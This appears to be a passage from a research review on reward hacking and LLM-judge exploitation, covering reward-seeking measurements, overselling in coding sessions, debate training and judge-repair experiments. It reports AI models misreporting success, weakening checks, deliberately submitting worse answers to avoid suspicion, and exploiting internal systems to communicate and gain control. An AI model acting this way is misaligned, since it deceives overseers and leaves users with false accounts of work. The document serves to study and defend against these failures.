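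In these cases the model found the answer or interfered with the check, without having to convince a reader. They show that models pursue scores by unintended means when the reward is verifiable, which is a reason to expect trouble with any reward, but they are little evidence of how often models fool an LLM judge. Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In tests that METR published in 2025, a model cheated on a task 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use methods the task's designer had likely intended.

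Two items in Rogero's review are closer to judge exploitation. In the first, OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score replies higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it mentioned these creatures more, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The exploit was harmless, but it had the same structure as the planted biases in CHERRL, and it reached a product. OpenAI could trace it because mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a tendency to overstate results would be harder to trace.

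The second is an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce. It examined transcripts of ordinary users' coding sessions for overselling, which meant lying about whether the task had succeeded, and for weakening the checks on the model's work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. These results suggest that the overselling Greenblatt describes also occurs outside specialised research, if less often in its severe forms.

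Developers' reports include cases that combine the two kinds of failure. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Getting the answers defeated the test, and lowering the score was an attempt to mislead whoever read the result.

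It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's study found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. *ImpossibleBench*, which tests models on tasks they can't complete honestly, also found that they generally do, but with Anthropic's models as the exception. *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long programming tasks, found less cheating among more capable models. Rogero is more confident that the methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

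### Siding with the grader

A model can fool its grader without representing it, but one that worked out what the grader rewards would be more worrying, because it could adapt to a new grader without further training. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried to measure how much models do this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To test for this, they changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbook passages that treated some claim about the grader as fact. Simply telling the model what the grader rewards would be a poor test, because it may suspect a trick and behave as it thinks the tester would like.

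They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards a certain feature, such as a particular style of Python loop, while the model's users or developers prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite

A model scores 100 points if it always follows the grader, −100 if it always follows the other party, and zero if it ignores both. Because the two parties always disagree, imitating whatever the documents mention most would not in itself lead a model to favour the grader.

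Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, all from before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the choice was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between how often the models sided with each stayed fairly flat, so they had not just become more obedient to everyone. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

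In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
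| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was given any of the documents, the late model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents about rewarding task completion therefore changed little, while those about rewarding honesty made it keep the promise almost every time. The model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended largely on what it had learned would score well.

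The researchers checked their method on models whose leanings they already knew. An open OpenAI model that others had trained to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5 moved much less, which matched its trainers' impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

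The experiment has limits as evidence about deployed models. The stages tested came before OpenAI's safety training, which might have reduced the effect. The documents described a grader that gives verifiable rewards, so the result bears on graders in general more than on LLM judges. The result also may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication posted in December 2026, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may be specific to o3.

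Newer models provide some related evidence. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic reports that such awareness can affect Claude Fable 5's behaviour, but was mostly a passive expectation of a grade. When researchers suppressed it, the model mainly changed its habits of style and presentation.

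### Why concern for the grader might spread

Højmark and colleagues suggest that considering the grader is useful in almost every training task, so training keeps reinforcing it. If training covers 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward only there, while the habit of considering what the grader wants may earn reward on all 1,000. Even if the habit starts out far rarer than the trick, it has many more chances to be reinforced.

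*Physics of RL* works this out in a simplified mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity. The idea resembles exposure, but it depends on how many tasks reward a pattern as well as how often the pattern appears. If this is right, training on a wider range of tasks, the usual remedy for narrow tricks, could encourage the more general trick of reward-seeking reasoning.

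A toy model shows only what follows from its assumptions. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring the process in actual training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could eventually show whether a habit like overselling spreads because graders reward it directly or because it accompanies something else they reward.

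### Which part of training is responsible

Greenblatt attributes the overselling mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Greenblatt argues that models most often skipped difficult parts of a task whose absence was hard to notice. A grader that can't detect an omission will reward a confident report over an honest account of failure. Greenblatt calls part of this account speculative, including the idea that models have acquired a general drive towards apparent success. Greenblatt thinks a mix of separate habits causes much of the behaviour.

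Controlled training can produce habits like these. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When the reward scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations were less prone to this problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports other experiments in which models learned to overstate the correctness of their answers, sometimes while their ordinary performance scores stayed the same or improved. These experiments show that the cause Greenblatt proposes is real, but not that it affected Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

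Human ratings could have had the same effect. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on both human and AI feedback, and a hurried human rater may also prefer a report full of completed items to one that admits a gap. Some tricks work only on models, so if deployed models often addressed their graders or wrote fake verdicts, that would suggest LLM judges were the cause. But Greenblatt describes polished reports, checkmarks and long lists of achievements, which might impress a human or an LLM.

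Flawed tests and other mechanical rewards probably explain some of the rest. The models avoided checking whether a whole program worked and instead wrote narrow tests that were likely to pass. Greenblatt guesses that training had associated failed tests with low reward. Opus 4.5 also tended to declare a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text. It could have learned this without any judge if training penalized long answers or counted overrunning the limit as failure.

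Some of the failures may come from a lack of ability. A model that doesn't understand a requirement can't report that it missed it, and Greenblatt says it is often unclear whether the problem is ability or motivation. The best evidence against a lack of ability is that the models often admitted the omission as soon as Greenblatt asked. But being asked also gives a model a hint that something is missing. Greenblatt mentions a model that, when told to look for problems in some work, kept asking where the problem was although there was none. A fair test would put the same question to a model that had finished its task and count how often it wrongly confessed.

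Imitation may also explain some overselling. People overstate their progress too, and a model trained on human writing has learned from many confident status reports. Models also tend to continue in the style of the text in front of them, so one misleading write-up can lead to another. Rogero notes that models can exploit a flawed measure without reinforcement learning, although one benchmark study associates reinforcement learning with higher rates of exploitation. Imitation alone can't easily explain the o3 results, since every stage of that run had learned from the same human text and only the amount of reinforcement learning differed. However, those results concern siding with a grader, and these studies include no comparable series of results for overselling.

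A developer could separate these causes by training three copies of one model on the same tasks, with rewards from people for one, an LLM judge for another and tests for the third, and then counting each copy's false claims of completion. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because its mix of rewards isn't public. On present evidence, LLM judges plausibly contribute to the overselling in deployed models, but nobody has measured how much.

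### Ordinary corner-cutting or an early warning

According to Greenblatt, many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe that current models are really trying to do what they should. There is a fairly strong case that the failures are ordinary corner-cutting. The models usually admit what they left out when asked, which would be unlikely if they were pursuing a hidden plan. Greenblatt would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but doesn't think the models have coherent goals of their own or are sabotaging the work. Customers also dislike false reports, so companies have good commercial reasons to fix the problem. In April, Greenblatt estimated that within a year the problem had about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced and about a 45% chance of being nearly eliminated, on tasks as hard for the newer models as the current tasks were for Opus.

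Greenblatt is still worried, because those incentives apply mainly to failures customers notice. When experts disagree about the work and checking it is nearly as hard as doing it, a company may not know that anything is wrong. Greenblatt calls one possible future "Slopolis", in which highly capable models produce work that looks good but is poor, including the safety research people would rely on to control later models.

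If training rewards gaming the grader and the company discards any model that behaves badly in use, the surviving models will be those that game their training but behave well when customers are watching. Some may simply have habits that don't carry over from training to use. But a model that has its own aims and cooperates in both settings to gain influence later would survive too. Greenblatt adds that companies may start training on real customers' tasks to fix the present problems, which could reward models for deceiving people over longer periods.

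Reward-seeking would also make the danger harder to measure. If a model behaves well because it expects a grade, a good result on a safety test shows little about how it would behave when it doesn't expect one. Højmark and colleagues note that further training might not help, because a well-intentioned model and a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader give the same answers as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Punishing a mistake may only teach the reward-seeker more about what its grader rewards.

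Experiments have given different results on whether learning to cheat makes a model worse in other ways. Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which learning to cheat greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without the wider damage. The model in the Anthropic study was also trained on synthetic documents, so the outcome may depend on what a model learns about cheating as well as on the rewards it receives.

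Real incidents have already gone beyond misleading reports. Rogero recounts that for more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and they went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. There was no LLM judge to persuade, so this is poor evidence about judge exploitation, but it does undercut the assumption that models which cheat for a score will cheat only in small ways.

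The two views lead to different predictions. If the problem is ordinary corner-cutting, false reports should become rarer on all tasks, whether they are easy or hard to check. If training selects for whatever graders miss, false reports should disappear where people can check them but persist elsewhere. Greenblatt thinks this second outcome is very likely. A developer could test for it on work whose results become clear only later, such as forecasts or long engineering projects, by comparing the model's original reports with what turned out to be true.

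## Experiments that try to stop the exploitation

With small models, researchers can change one part of the training and see whether the exploitation stops. If it does, that part was probably one of the causes. But most interventions change several things at once, so a success can have more than one explanation.

### A judge that solves the problem first

When Zhou told a judge to recompute each problem before scoring it, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the same judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's whole solution, but it now accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. That is roughly one answer, since the sample had only 128 questions and the policy got about 90 of them wrong.

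The change also helped a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters. Its J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, rose from 0.08 to 0.91, and it accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

In a stricter version, the judge never saw the policy's solution. It solved the problem itself, and a program compared the two final answers. On the full set of 1,319 questions, this judge accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers included those the policy had learned to write during training, and the same judge accepted 91% of these when it scored them directly. So the judge could catch these errors but usually didn't when it had a finished solution to score.

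Longer reasoning may explain part of the improvement. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens when it solved problems, but only 256 when it scored solutions. It might have caught more errors if it had also had 2,048 tokens for scoring. The requirement to match also changes how solutions are scored, because the final decision no longer depends on the judge's impression of the solution.

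Zhou used the stricter version as a training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary scoring judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. With the Gemma policy, the stricter judge's false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in three runs. Only two of these runs are informative, because the policy with the third seed hadn't exploited the ordinary judge either.

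This result fits the independence bound, which allowed at most 7% false positives. The reward removed the incentive to write convincing errors, but it didn't make the policies better at arithmetic. Even training with the answer key had raised accuracy by only three points in runs this short.

### Why the answers have to match

The method works on arithmetic because two correct solutions end in the same number, so a program can compare the numbers without reading the rest of either solution. But two correct programs can differ in every line, so even after writing its own program, a judge has to read the policy's program to decide whether it works. The policy's text can then influence the verdict again.

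In Zhou's programming experiment, a judge picked the best of 16 candidate programs for each problem, and Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge approved its pick and how often the pick passed hidden tests. When a judge with 8 billion parameters sketched its own algorithm first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, the gap also ended at 23 points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, it grew from 59 to 64 points, probably because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

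Even when answers can be compared, requiring them to match the judge's own works poorly if the judge is weak. The judge in the competition-mathematics experiments solved about 67% of the problems. If it had rewarded only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected every correct answer to the remaining third, where the policy most needed to improve. The method therefore suits a judge that is better at the task than the policy, but developers who use today's models to train stronger ones need a method that works with a weaker judge.

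### Training against three judges at once

Adding judges from other companies did not stop the exploitation in Zhou's experiment, though it should have if the policy was exploiting only one judge's quirks. Zhou rewarded the policy only when judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted its answer. The three judges together accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards, while the policy's accuracy did not change.

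J for the whole panel fell from 0.36 to 0.06. Adding the false-positive rate to J gives the share of correct answers that the panel accepted. That share rose only from about 77% to 79%, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

Training against the panel may even have taught the policy to write errors that more judges accept. A larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. When a single judge supplied the reward, the larger judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 77%, although Zhou measured this on different questions. A policy that has to satisfy three judges can't rely on a trick that works on only one, so training favours errors that all three accept.

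A stricter judge from another model family helped somewhat. When the Llama judge alone rewarded a Qwen policy, the judge–truth gap after training was 40 points, compared with 61 points when the policy's own base model was the judge. The Llama judge's strictness may explain the difference more than its independence does, because it accepted fewer wrong answers from the start.

These results count against the idea that flaws peculiar to each judge are the main cause. They don't show that every panel would fail, because the three judges had between 4 and 12 billion parameters and all scored finished solutions. Zhou didn't train a policy against a panel in which one member solved the problem independently or ran code.

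### Adding a critic

Debate training gives the judge a second text to read, written by a critic that earns reward when the solution loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in 2018, and Kenton and colleagues tested it on the competition problems described earlier. One policy played both roles with different instructions:

1. As the solver, it reasoned privately and then wrote a solution.
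2. As the critic, it read the problem and the visible solution, reasoned privately and wrote a short critique.
3. The frozen judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

After training, only the solver's first answer matters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would discard the critic when people use the model, since the critic's purpose is to make the solver's reward more accurate.

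The critic lowers the average reward for errors that the judge might otherwise miss. Suppose the judge misses a mistake 60% of the time when it reads the solution alone, but only 20% of the time when the critic has pointed the mistake out. The average reward for a solution with this mistake would be 0.6 without a critic and 0.2 with one that finds it. The critic also improves during training, so a trick that works early on may stop working once the critic learns to point it out.

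In debate training, the judge's agreement with the hidden answer key held roughly steady for much longer than in the runs without a critic. The policy's accuracy rose and then stayed near its peak. The table gives the peaks on unseen problems.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% |

Debate therefore recovered

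(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by training with a judge instead of the answer key. The percentage is imprecise, because it divides one small difference by another and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. The researchers put the lower end of their 95% interval for that figure at 75.85%. If that were the true peak, the same two-point gain would be about 66% of the gap.

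They also calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although when a problem is hard, they all tend to be wrong.

The stable accuracy matters more than the two-point difference, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when a single-player run has peaked. With debate, a developer who kept training would still have ended up with a model close to its best.

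### How much of the benefit came from slower training

Debate also slowed the solver's learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses, with or without a critic. The researchers don't report a single-player run with learning slowed in the same way.

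Slow training probably isn't the whole explanation. If debate had only delayed the usual pattern, its accuracy should have peaked at about the same level as in the single-player runs, but it peaked higher. The solver also stopped improving before the end of the run. When the researchers matched solvers against critics from different stages of training, the critic improved steadily for about the first quarter of the run and the solver for about the first 40%.

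Late in training with a critic, the solver didn't write fake approvals in the judge's name, which had appeared in nearly every output when it trained without one. It still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a sound problem flawed.

Preliminary experiments suggest that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. When the researchers used a frozen model as the critic, the results were no better than with no critic. This fits Brown-Cohen and Kenton's hypothesis that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, since a frozen judge and a frozen critic together are still a fixed source. But Gould and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic raised accuracy, while optimizing the critic added little. They imitated debate training by sampling many outputs and keeping the best, which never changes the model's weights, so their method may miss strategies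 that emerge only over a long training run.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues next deliberately weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge faster than the normal one. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable with a critic, and most reliable when the solver could also answer the critique before the judge voted. Accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest when the solver could respond.

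The policy trained against the weakened judge with a rebuttal came close to the accuracy reached with the normal judge and one critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no benefit, perhaps because one critique already kept that judge's verdicts stable. So the rebuttal seems to make up for checking that a judge can't do alone.

Slower training is again a possible alternative explanation. The training program trains one randomly chosen turn per problem, so the opening solution gets half of the training with two turns and only a third with three.

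The transcripts show why a rebuttal might help a weak judge. With a single critique, the critic bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge's short verdicts went back to discussing the mathematics. The researchers call this a tentative positive sign, but add that neither player's later turns were what they had hoped for.

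*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate between models that weren't trained to debate with a single model arguing its case. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. A judge has to understand a critic's objection to learn from it, and the weakened judge in the training experiments may still have been capable enough to do so.

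### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic rewarded for persuading the judge has the same incentive to exploit it as the solver does. In Kenton and colleagues' first experiments, the critiques grew much longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor whichever side wrote more. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the policy's accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the solver toward correct ones.

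The researchers responded with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. These limits made the successful runs possible, but they didn't make the critic honest. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which convinced the judge, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a number had to be real, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for catastrophic flaws. At 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

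Changing the critic's instructions made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, whichever prompt it had. Conceding lowered the critic's reward, so training discouraged it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a dishonest critic as long as the solver's first answers are good. They see the critic as a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible. They worry more about the word limits, which may also cut out objections that take longer to explain, such as those to a subtle flaw. They expect debate training to produce an exploitative critic unless something restrains the players.

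Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, ran a similar experiment with a different mix of results. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to make spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training instead of staying stable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy in that study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task artificially hard. The two studies also used different models, problems and debate rules, so nobody knows which difference explains the results.

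In both studies, the solver could improve even while the critic misled the judge. In one of Kenton's runs with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to steer the judge to the wrong conclusion. Later in training, the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge accepted them, yet the solver's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

The type of error may explain this. A solver that fools the judge gets reward for wrong answers, while a critic that fools the judge mostly takes reward away from correct ones. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted errors, rejecting correct answers slowed learning, but accepting wrong answers in a regular pattern did far more damage. The solver gains by being right as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones. That difference in rejection rates disappears once the critic wins almost every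 time, as it did without word limits.

The critic may have more trouble persuading the judge with honest arguments than checking the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify frozen solutions as correct or incorrect, rewarding it for matching the true labels, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They trained another to convince the judge of the true verdict, and its reward rose only slowly. They suggest that the judge either was too inconsistent to give a clear signal or changed its verdict too rarely.

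### Simpler changes that failed

Researchers also tried two simpler ways to make the judge's work easier without a critic. In the first, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped that a correct solution would expose the errors in a wrong one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it had exploited a judge that saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. A forced choice also rewards a wrong solution whenever both are wrong. This was a preliminary test, and the researchers didn't examine its transcripts in detail.

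The second idea was to make solutions easier to check by requiring the solver to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than in the ordinary runs and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The clearer layout also didn't lead the judge to check the steps well enough to stop the exploitation.

### Retraining the judge on known tricks

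Zhao and colleagues, whose policy had learned to write only the opening of a solution, tried to repair the judge. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RMs.

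The table shows how often several versions of the judge accepted the ten empty responses from the earlier tests, none of which were among the added examples. Cohen's kappa measures the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not retrained | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
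| Master-RM, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM, 32 billion parameters | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading, and the added examples removed most of the remaining vulnerability. The examples also protected the judge against responses that differed from them, such as single punctuation marks and headings in other languages, without making it noticeably worse at normal grading.

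However, these results are for fixed responses, and a policy in training can switch to others. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the exploited pattern blocked, the policy exploited a different one, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs. Retraining the judge should last longer because it is broader than blocking one string, but Huang and colleagues' retrained judge still failed in training, even though it was more accurate than the original. Rejecting empty answers also doesn't protect against a complete solution with one wrong sum, like those in Zhou's experiments.

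### What the results say about the cause

The table compares the interventions by what the judge had to go on besides the answer it was judging.

| Intervention | Additional information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solving first, then matching (Zhou) | The judge's own answer | Almost no false positives |
| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Objections from an opponent | Stable verdicts, if critiques were short |
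| Two solutions side by side (Kenton and colleagues) | A rival solution from the same policy | Faster exploitation |
| Numbered steps (Kenton and colleagues) | None | Lower peak, faster decline |
| Panel of three judges (Zhou) | None | More wrong answers accepted |
| Blocking one pattern (Lyu and colleagues) | None | A different pattern took over |

In the two successful experiments, the judge received information that the writer of the answer couldn't shape to its own advantage. A second solution gave the judge new information too, but its writer also had an incentive to look convincing. This suggests that judge exploitation depends on the policy controlling everything the judge reads about an answer. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges fit the same pattern, since they analyzed the policy's text at length and accepted rules the policy had invented.

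A judge's error rate may matter less than whether its errors are systematic. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that policies learned to exploit systematic flaws in the monitors meant to catch reward hacking. Simulated monitors with purely random errors worked as well or better at similar or lower accuracy.

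The judge's ability still matters, because both successes depended on it. A judge that can't solve the problem gains little from answering first, and weakening the judge sped up exploitation with or without a critic. But Zhou's scoring judge could have caught most of the errors it accepted, so its scoring procedure was a bigger problem than any lack of ability.

This explanation rests on two successful methods and a handful of failures, all in mathematics. It also doesn't explain why frozen critics failed, since the solver didn't control their objections either. Perhaps the solver learned to write solutions that the frozen critic couldn't fault. If so, an independent source of information protects the judge only while it keeps up with the policy.

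### Tasks without a checkable answer

Matching answers would work only for the parts of a task that have a definite result. A judge could commit to a diagnosis before it reads a medical report, or to a figure before it reads a financial analysis, but it couldn't grade an essay by checking whether it matches another good essay. Zhou suggests that on open-ended tasks the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests. Tests that run as code should be hard to influence with persuasive writing. A rubric offers less protection, because the judge still has to read the policy's text to decide whether it meets each criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the judges used rubrics written in advance, and the policies still earned a lot of undeserved credit.

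Debate doesn't need a matching answer, so of these methods it is the best candidate for essays, advice and research. It might even suit these tasks better than mathematics in one respect. In the mathematics experiments, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that, because a flawed solution can still end in the right number, and Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to work out the answer itself. When the task is to write a sound argument, pointing out the flaw is enough to show that the argument fails.

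Open-ended tasks are harder in other respects, as Kenton and colleagues warn. The critic already earned partial rewards by quibbling about the wording of competition problems, even though these are unusually precise. Nearly every sentence of an essay or policy recommendation is open to some objection, so a critic could always find something to attack. A word limit would also do more harm where a fair objection takes several paragraphs to explain.

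Debate also assumes that both players try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that already misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose debate for training models that don't yet do this, rather than for controlling models that might.

For open-ended tasks, they suggest training with a small judge and measuring progress with a stronger one. That check could fail, because Liu and colleagues' policies fooled the stronger judge as well. Medical cases with a hidden diagnosis would make a safer first test. If debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate on those cases, it would have passed a test closer to its intended use. If the critic won because it kept raising plausible doubts, the mathematics results would have depended on answers being simply right or wrong.
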